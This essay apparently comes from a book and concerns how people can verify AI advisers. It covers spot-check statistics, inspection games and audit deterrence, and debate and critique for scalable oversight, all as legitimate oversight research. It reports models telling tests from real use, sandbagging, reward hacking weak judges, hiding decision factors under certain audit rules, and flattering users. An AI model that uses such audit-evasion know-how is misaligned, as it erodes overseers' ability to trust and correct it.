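Goldman thought that a track record may be a novice's best evidence about an expert, but somebody has to compile the record. A *spot check* lets an overseer do this with less work, by checking a sample of the adviser's outputs to learn about the rest. Suppose a tenants' advice service has an AI answer 10,000 questions about leases each month. The service's lawyer can't read them all, so she draws 300 answers at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no mistakes. Some of the other 9,700 may still be wrong, but her result makes it unlikely that a large share are.

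### What a clean sample shows

If the AI gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, a randomly chosen answer is right with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The lawyer can ask how large *e* would have to be for a clean sample to be a surprise. If she counts anything with a probability below 5% as a surprise, she solves

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. This gives the *rule of three*, which says that if *n* checks turn up no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The lawyer's 300 clean checks therefore support an error rate below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 clean checks, or 25 years of full-time work at ten minutes per check.

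The 95% means that if the AI got 1% of its answers wrong, about one in 20 samples of 300 answers would still contain no mistakes. An AI that got 0.5% wrong would produce a sample with no mistakes 22% of the time, so the lawyer can't use such a sample to tell it from a perfect one. A single mistake in her sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and she would need about 470 checks in total, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1%.

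Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. AI developers also report tests that found no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate of misgrading could still be as high as one in 930.

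Reichherzer and colleagues write that "Zero is not a rate", meaning that a test with no failures doesn't show how rare failures are. They gave a small open model extra training to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The original and retrained models typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs each, so the runs couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand runs. They propose a method that needs fewer runs, which reverses the effect of the training until failures become common, measures the failure rate at that point and extrapolates back. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But the method needs the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, which a customer of a commercial chatbot usually can't get.

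The limit of 3/*n* is also a poor basis for a decision. Take the translator from earlier, who should pay for a $10 check if the chatbot errs more than about 2% of the time. After 60 clean checks, the rule of three gives a limit of 5%, so she would keep checking if she relied on it. But if she started out thinking every error rate was equally likely, she should now expect an error rate of 1.6% and stop checking. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this kind of reason that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends starting from what one already knows, such as how similar systems have performed, because different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can lead to conflicting advice.

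The service needs a lower error rate if it gives more answers, though volume is only one factor. A random sample of 300 supports an error rate below 1% for a million answers as well as for 10,000, but 1% of a million is 10,000 wrong answers, compared with 100 for the smaller set. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation for several definitions of failure, because the count depends on whether, for example, gibberish is included or only harmful output.

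### When the check misses errors

The rule of three assumes that the lawyer catches every mistake in her sample. If she catches only a share *d* of them, she objects to an answer with probability *de*, where *e* is the error rate, and *n* checks without an objection support an upper bound of 3/(*dn*) on the error rate. Her 300 checks without an objection therefore support an upper bound of 1.25% if she catches 80% of mistakes, but only 5% if she catches 20%. At the lower detection rate, she would need 1,500 such checks to bring the bound down to 1%.

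Detection rates that low do occur. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that reviewed the conversations of AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about one in five kinds of error. The paper concludes that someone who knows only that such a judge flagged nothing cannot put any limit on the true error rate. To do that, she needs independent human evidence of how often the judge misses errors.

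False alarms distort the count in the other direction. If the check flags right answers at a rate *f*, and a share *s* of all answers draws a flag, the true error rate is

*e* = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a check flags 8% of all answers and 5% of the correct ones. If it catches 80% of errors, the true error rate is 4%, and if it catches 20%, the rate is 20%. The second estimate is also much less certain. If the check had flagged 9% of all answers, the first estimate would rise to about 5% and the second to about 27%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when *d* is close to *f*.

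The service also has to estimate *d* and *f*, usually by having people recheck some of the answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these people's own mistakes add further uncertainty. The judge's measured detection rate may be the rate at which it agrees with people who are sometimes wrong.

### What the sample has to resemble

The lawyer's conclusion about the unchecked answers depends on three assumptions: she drew her sample at random, conditions have stayed the same, and the next questions will be like the ones she sampled.

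The first assumption fails if the lawyer checks only the answers that tenants complain about. Tenants are more likely to complain about unwelcome answers, and a tenant wrongly told that she may leave her lease has no reason to complain until the landlord sues. The lawyer also learns much less from checking 300 answers that all depend on the same clause than from checking 300 varied ones, because one misunderstanding of that clause would make them all wrong.

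The second assumption fails when the developer updates the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the new version began flattering its users, which no one could have predicted from a clean record for the old version. Strictly, the lawyer has to start counting again after every update, and 300 checks take her 50 hours. She can keep some confidence from the old record if she has reason to think the update didn't change how the model answers legal questions. A record can also become outdated without any change to the model, such as when a new tenancy law makes last year's correct answer wrong.

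The third assumption is unreliable because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one complex task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. They also cite work on language models that could recognise letters but not reliably count them.

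A sample with no errors can miss such a weakness. Suppose 2% of the service's questions concern commercial leases rather than homes. A random sample of 300 will include about six of them, and six clean checks show only that the error rate on commercial leases is below 39%. An AI that got 39% of commercial lease questions wrong and everything else right would have an overall error rate of 0.8%, within the lawyer's limit. To support "below 1%" for commercial leases, she needs 300 clean checks on commercial leases alone.

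### Permission for one use at a time

Konrad and colleagues conclude from this unevenness that permission to use an AI should cover a specific use rather than the model in general. The same model might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for making unsupervised diagnoses. Whoever builds the model into a service would be responsible for showing that it works there.

Konrad and colleagues mainly argue against requiring people to understand an AI's inner workings before they let it make important decisions. Hospitals authorise surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that tests miss, and that it may be the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but they deny that it is enough. In one clinical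 study they cite, researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal state far better than the model's answers reflected them, a gap of 53 percentage points.

In place of that demand, they propose a measure called *Verification Coverage*, which has six parts:

| Part | What it asks about a particular use |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | What share of actual use falls within the authorised purpose? |
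| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs, even as the AI becomes more able? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures or changes after release? |
| Accountability clarity | Which named person or body is responsible? |
| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? |
| Revocation readiness | What would trigger withdrawal, and who decides? |

Each part scores one if it is present and well documented, and zero otherwise. Permission depends on the lowest score, so a single zero blocks it. Konrad and colleagues prefer this to an average because a good appeals process doesn't make up for having no way to notice that the system has stopped working.

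The rule would be demanding. Konrad and colleagues graded existing regulation in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each part, and every field got at least one low grade. In medicine it was for monitoring, since the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a forward-looking study of performance after release. If a low grade counts as a zero, a deployment that only met the usual standard in its field would fail in all five fields. Some uses would fail because no one can check the outputs at all. The researchers accept this, and in such cases would let an AI support a named person's decision but not make it.

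A yes-or-no score doesn't show how much monitoring is enough. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests setting a separate "failure budget" for each use, a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts three times as much as a medium-severity one and six times as much as a low-severity one. A bank's credit decisions and its internal search tool would get different budgets even if they ran on the same model. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 checks with no failures to support a budget of ten failures per 1,000, and about 3,000 to support a budget of one.

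### Advisers that respond to being checked

So far the adviser's mistakes have not depended on whether anyone might notice them, but some advisers do consider the chance of being caught. Suppose the service also pays a freelancer for each answer, and he can either read the lease or guess. If he guesses undetected, he gains *g*, the value of the time he saves. If the service catches him guessing, he gains nothing and loses *F*, perhaps because it ends his contract.

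The service audits each answer with probability *a*, and an audit detects a guess with probability *d*, so it catches him with probability *ad*. On average, guessing brings him

(1 − *ad*)*g* − *adF*.

This is zero or less when

*a* ≥ *g* / [*d*(*g* + *F*)].

If *g* is 1 and *F* is 4, the service has to audit 25% of his answers when audits detect 80% of guesses, and all of them when audits detect 20%. Other penalties change the figures greatly:

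| Cost of being caught (*F*) | Audits needed if *d* = 0.8 | Audits needed if *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 99 | 1.25% | 5% |

With no penalty, audits deter him only if the service audits every answer and never misses a guess. Deterrence also depends on the share of answers audited, whereas under the rule of three, 300 random checks estimate an error rate as well for a million answers as for 10,000. With *d* at 0.8, auditing 300 answers in 10,000 deters cheating only if the penalty is at least about 41 times the gain from cheating. Auditing 300 in a million requires a penalty more than 4,000 times the gain.

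### Tickets, treaties and loans

The mathematics comes from *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break a rule. According to Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), serious work on these games began in the early 1960s with studies for the US arms control agency. His simplest example is ticket control on Munich's public transport. By the audit formula with a perfect check, a passenger has no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of meeting an inspector is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors would need to check one passenger in 20.

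In Avenhaus's model, fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

An inspector who decides each day whether to inspect faces another problem. If nobody cheats, inspecting wastes money, so she stops, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The two sides settle into a pattern where she inspects some of the time and the other side cheats some of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies such games to one AI that solves problems and another that audits it, describes a "paradox of penalties" in which a harsher penalty leads the auditor to audit less, while the solver cheats as often as before. In laboratory experiments, people inspected less when penalties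 were higher, but cheaters responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

The inspector can escape this by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a few inspections over many periods. If she commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as she has inspections left. Suppose she has one inspection for ten periods, and the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from a violation. She should inspect in the first period with probability 1/14. If she still has the inspection with two periods left, the probability rises to 1/6. Once she has used it, nothing deters the other side, so an overseer with a fixed number of audits should avoid revealing that none are left.

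In economics, Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who can learn a firm's profits only through an audit, which the firm pays for. If the firm's payments depended on unaudited reports, it would always report low profits. Under the best contract with a fixed audit rule, the firm owes a set amount and is audited only when it reports profits too low to pay it. This resembles an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, though he assumed that an audit always reveals the truth.

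His result suggests auditing mainly the reports that an adviser would gain from making falsely. From an AI that writes code, "finished, and all the tests pass" deserves more suspicion than "I couldn't do it". But the rule must not make honest reports more likely to be audited. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models choose how to report the factors behind a decision. The models overwhelmingly chose to conceal the factors when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported and the researchers spelled out the payoffs, but overwhelmingly told the truth when the chance was the same whatever they reported.

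*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines how much an overseer should audit. It assumes that when several choices serve people equally well, they will settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. In one example, an honest claimant receives 1 and a false claimant receives 2, minus a penalty of 4 if audited. Below an audit rate of 25%, everybody eligible for the smaller payment lies, and above it everybody is honest. At exactly 25%, lying and honesty pay equally and people are assumed to lie, so the auditor should set the rate slightly higher. Harsher penalties let her audit less without losing anything, provided she commits to the rate.

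Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show that auditing much more than is needed to deter lying does harm when audits raise false alarms. Suppose a loan applicant can earn a qualification at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught leaves her 2 worse off than being accepted. A 20% chance of being caught gives her an expected loss of 0.4, which cancels what she would save by lying. Beyond that, applicants like her already have nothing to gain by lying, so extra audits only flag more honest applicants. A lender that loses nothing from false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few audits, while society as a whole does better with milder penalties and more audits.

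### Whether an AI has anything to lose

Unlike the freelancer, who needs his income, a chatbot loses no income when it gets caught guessing, and it often won't remember the incident in its next conversation. If nothing replaces *F*, the first row of the table applies, and audits cannot deter the chatbot from guessing.

The clearest counterpart to *F* is a penalty during training, when being caught changes how the model behaves afterwards. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested such penalties, making rarer audits more severe to keep the average penalty the same. The rarest audits had a 2% chance and a penalty of 50, and the most frequent had a 20% chance and a penalty of 5. The frequent, mild audits worked better, although by the audit formula the two should deter about equally well. The trained models' answers won 67.2% of comparisons under the rare, severe audits and 66.6% with no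 audits, and their win rate rose by about four percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit frequency. Training may respond mainly to penalties that actually occur, and rare ones hardly ever occur in a short run.

After training, a penalty can affect a model's behaviour only if the model takes it into account. In the experiment on reporting factors, models did so when told the payoffs, but they responded much less when they had to work out the best report from a description of the audit rule. An operator could threaten to replace a model that cheats, but the threat would work only on a model that acts to avoid replacement, and such a model would be harder to control in other ways.

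The developer, at least, can lose customers or lose a legal case, as Air Canada did over its chatbot. The audit formula then applies to the developer's decision whether to release a careless model. The advice service's audits matter if their results reach the developer's customers or a court.

### Tests that the adviser recognises

An AI may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, much as Munich's fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study that asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, and people scored 0.92. Another study found that people can prompt or train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on other tests.

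An overseer has to audit far more answers to deter an adviser that can recognise audits. With *g* at 1, *F* at 4 and *d* at 0.8, auditing 25% of answers was enough. If the adviser recognises three audits in four, never mistakes real work for an audit, and cheats only when it sees no sign of one, the overseer has to audit 57%. If it recognises every audit, only auditing all its work will deter it. Training can also lower *d*. Konrad and colleagues cite a finding that training on people's ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them.

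The lawyer at the advice service can keep the AI from recognizing a test by choosing which answers to audit after it has written them. A real question from last month contains no sign that she will pick it. Spot checks have this advantage over tests with invented questions, but they come too late when an answer has already done serious harm.

Even a long, honest record on real work may not carry over to a case where the adviser has much more to gain. If *g* is 100 instead of 1 and *F* is still 4, the formula gives an audit rate of 120%, so even auditing every answer would not be enough. An adviser that answered 300,000 routine questions honestly could still cheat in the high-gain case, and the overseer has to judge that answer as if there were no record.

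## Using AI to help people check AI

Checking 300 answers takes the lawyer at the tenants' advice service 50 hours. A second AI could do some of that work, for example by looking for mistakes in the adviser's answers and showing her where they are. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or work faster than they do. They have studied methods including critique, decomposition, debate, and prover and verifier training, all of which still leave some of the judging to a person.

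### Critique

In critique, one model reads another's answer and points to a possible flaw, which a person then confirms or dismisses. For example, the critique might be that an answer about clause 14 of the lease ignores clause 31, which the lawyer can check by reading clause 31.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help paid reviewers find flaws in a model's answers. Working alone, the reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of the answers. When they also saw the critiques, they did so in 78% and took about as long. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, but some were more serious. The figures count the criticisms reviewers made, so they would overstate the benefit if fluent critiques can persuade people of flaws that aren't there.

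AI critics raise some false objections. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI-26. Respondents valued the AI's ability to catch technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained about nitpicking and reviews that misread the paper.

A critic that raises many false alarms can still save time. Suppose 50 of the service's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The lawyer then has 230 objections to review, of which only 40 are justified. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes her under eight hours, while checking every answer at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. The critic doesn't object to the other ten wrong answers, so she will miss those unless she also checks some of the answers it passed.

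She may also misjudge the objections. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, including some verdicts that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct verdicts.

### Decomposition

Decomposition divides a large question into parts small enough for a person to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called *factored cognition*, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks she can solve in a manageable time. In 2018, Paul Christiano and others proposed *iterated amplification*, which combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for harder ones.

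The person still has to judge each part, and somebody has to judge whether the parts together settle the question or leave something out, such as the neighbouring town's plan in the reservoir argument.

Judging the separate steps of an argument is also hard. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

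Zhang and his co-authors work out when a series of small checks is enough, given that the person checking may make mistakes. In one of their examples, an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. If a long schedule violates only one requirement, a few random checks will probably miss it, just as they would probably miss a single faulty step in the reservoir argument.

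Random checks work much better when an error would show up in many of the possible checks. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, with 100 rows and 100 columns each. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a million multiplications. *Freivalds' check* multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes at most 30,000 multiplications. It exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks.

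Each extra check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a correct answer, just as a longer argument gave the water manager more chances to object to a sound step.

### Debate over a sum

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debates, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which one won. A model is rewarded only for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's mistakes. In one example, a person is deciding where to go on holiday, and one model suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person can then decide by judging how long a passport takes, without comparing everything about the two places.

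A dispute over a sum shows how much work this can save. Suppose an AI adviser adds up a company's 1,024 invoices and reports a total of $512,900. Another AI, the challenger, says the total is wrong. Adding up the invoices herself would take the bookkeeper 1,023 additions. Instead, she asks the adviser to divide the invoices into two halves and give a total for each. If the two totals don't add up to $512,900, the adviser loses at once. If they do, but $512,900 is wrong, at least one of the two totals must also be wrong. The challenger has to name a wrong one, and the adviser then divides that half in the same way.

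| Halvings so far | Invoices in dispute | Adviser's total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | $512,900 | $512,000 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | $260,300 | $259,400 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | $128,200 | $127,300 |
| 5 | 673 to 704 | $17,400 | $16,500 |
| 9 | 699 to 700 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| 10 | 700 | $1,400 | $500 |

After ten halvings, only invoice 700 is left. The bookkeeper looks it up, finds that it is for $500, and declares the challenger the winner. She has done ten additions and opened one invoice. If the adviser's total had been right, the adviser could have given the correct total for every half, and the challenger would have ended up disputing a correct invoice.

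The saving grows with the size of the problem, since about a million invoices would need only 20 halvings. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for computations in general. One debater writes out every step, and the other names a step it says is wrong. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits of what they wrote.

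The bookkeeper must be able to see the real invoice, however. If the adviser could forge it, the debate would tell her nothing.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

Irving and his co-authors also proved a theorem about which questions a debate can settle. It concerns *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE includes everything in NP, as well as questions such as who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

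According to the theorem, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer after a polynomial-length debate, provided both debaters play optimally. If a single model gave an answer with a certificate, such a judge could handle only problems in NP. Go shows why an opponent helps. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two champions play the game out, she can count the score.

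The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best possible argument, which may take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge is an algorithm that applies its rule without mistakes, while a person may be tired or easily impressed. Irving and colleagues therefore call the complexity results "analogies only". For debates in front of people, they rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

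Later work relaxed the assumption about computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that an honest debater in the original scheme might need an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters then have to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose much of the advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

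### When neither side can find the flaw

The challenger could win the debate over the invoices because it could easily work out the correct total for each half. A dishonest debater can try to split a question so that its opponent can't easily work out the correct answer to each part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They trace it to work by Beth Barnes in 2020, where it arose in experiments.

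In their example, a dishonest adviser claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The adviser sorts the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both the adviser and the AI challenging it can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the challenger would have to factor the number to find out which, and that is practically impossible. If it guesses, it will probably pick a range with no factor in it and lose.

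In this case the challenger could show the judge the quick test instead. It may have nothing like that to show when its doubts come from experience that it can't turn into an argument. An engineer may be sure the reservoir is too small but unable to say which of the AI's 60 steps is wrong. The manager can't believe everyone who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

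Brown-Cohen and his co-authors propose a debate in which the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. The adviser, or *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the challenger, or *estimator*, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains or loses points in proportion to the error in the probability, depending on whether it named the right direction. In every round but the last, nobody has judged a claim yet, so the scoring compares the estimator's probabilities with its own estimates from the previous round.

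Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation. The estimator can also take into account that one of the ten claims must be false, so it never has to accept the prover's main claim.

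However, the estimator can use the same doubts against an honest prover. The theorem's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of its conclusion only slightly. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim fails is at most 20%, however the errors are related. By contrast, if an argument needs all 60 of its steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that it fails could be as high as 60%.

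If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, the prover loses, so this kind of debate rejects some true claims in order to keep out false ones. Its guarantee covers averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

### Training a model to be easier to check

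A developer can also train a model to write arguments that are easier to follow. In prover and verifier training, the developer rewards a strong model for writing solutions that a weaker model can verify. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others in which this training also made solutions easier for people to check in a limited time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this kind of training aims at clear reasoning rather than true conclusions, so the person still has to judge whether the argument is right.

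If the weaker model accepts a wrong solution, the training rewards the strong model for writing it. Over many rounds, the strong model may learn to exploit the weaker model's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the reward came only from the judge's verdict on the solution, the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

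In another version, the model also learned to play a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and gained whatever the solver lost. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with the correct answers. They consider the lasting reliability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. Where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

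The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. This is close to how people use a chatbot, except that the researchers often assign the model the wrong answer.

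The early results with people were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a long text did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges but let the debaters quote from it. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text and reported gains from debates between stronger language models. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the gains may therefore have come from the quotations rather than the arguments.

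In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately overall after a debate than after a consultancy. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy was 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The debate group had also started 2.7 points higher, so it improved by only about two points more than the consultancy group.

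*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started out with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

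| What people did | Right before | Right after | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Questioned one model | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate, then voted in a group | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a debate that left everyone guessing would also have raised accuracy, to 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people ended up right, and random guessing would produce at least that many right answers about 9% of the time. The voting results are further from what guessing would produce, but they come from regrouping the same answers, not from a new experiment. Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose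 from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, though this gain was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Accuracy did not improve further after the discussion, when it was 62.2%.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

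Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic helps an AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and the critic clearly helped in the three pairs that met both conditions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had written without checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

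Very weak judges may do better if the models cooperate rather than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened the stronger judges' results.

### When the checker shares the adviser's mistakes

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that having one AI check another without a person involved creates false confidence, because AI systems can have the same blind spots.

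Suppose the adviser gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checking model catches 90% of errors in a test with invented mistakes. If it does as well on the adviser's real mistakes, it misses five, and about 0.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. But if 30 of the 50 come from a misreading of tenancy law that both models learned from the same texts, the checker would miss all 30, along with two of the other 20. About 3.3% of the accepted answers would then be wrong, roughly six times the rate the service would expect from the test.

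Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, found an extreme case of shared errors in 48 reports that a model had written about forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. They compared the figure quoted in each report with the latest result of the model's own calculation. The two agreed in 43 reports, but both were wrong in 35 (81%) of those. Anyone who took agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 35 wrong figures. Shared errors were especially likely because both figures came from the same model's work.

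One reply is to use checkers that differ from the adviser and from each other. If a differently built model shared the misreading of tenancy law in only ten of the 30 cases and caught 90% of the other errors, about 12 wrong answers would get through both checks instead of 32. Carro and colleagues have some evidence that such differences help. Panels of seven AI judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and in the mixed panels the reverse was true. The mixed panels also differed in other ways, such as the personas the researchers gave the judges, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

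Another approach is to check some of the answers against the truth, which Bui and Mai call an *outcome audit*. They found the 35 shared errors by recalculating the figures from the original measurements. An outcome audit can reveal a blind spot no matter how many models share it, but only if someone can find out the right answers.

### Choosing a reviewer

Such audits can also show which reviewer to use. It seems natural to pick the model that does best on its own, but Bui and Mai show that this can go wrong. They used saved answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, on which four models had first answered alone and then reviewed one another's answers. On 1,000 of the questions, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right alone. They then reviewed the answers of a third model, Haiku-5-5, which had got 786 right:

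| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku-4-5 corrected slightly more mistakes, but it spoiled so many right answers that the team would have done better without a review.

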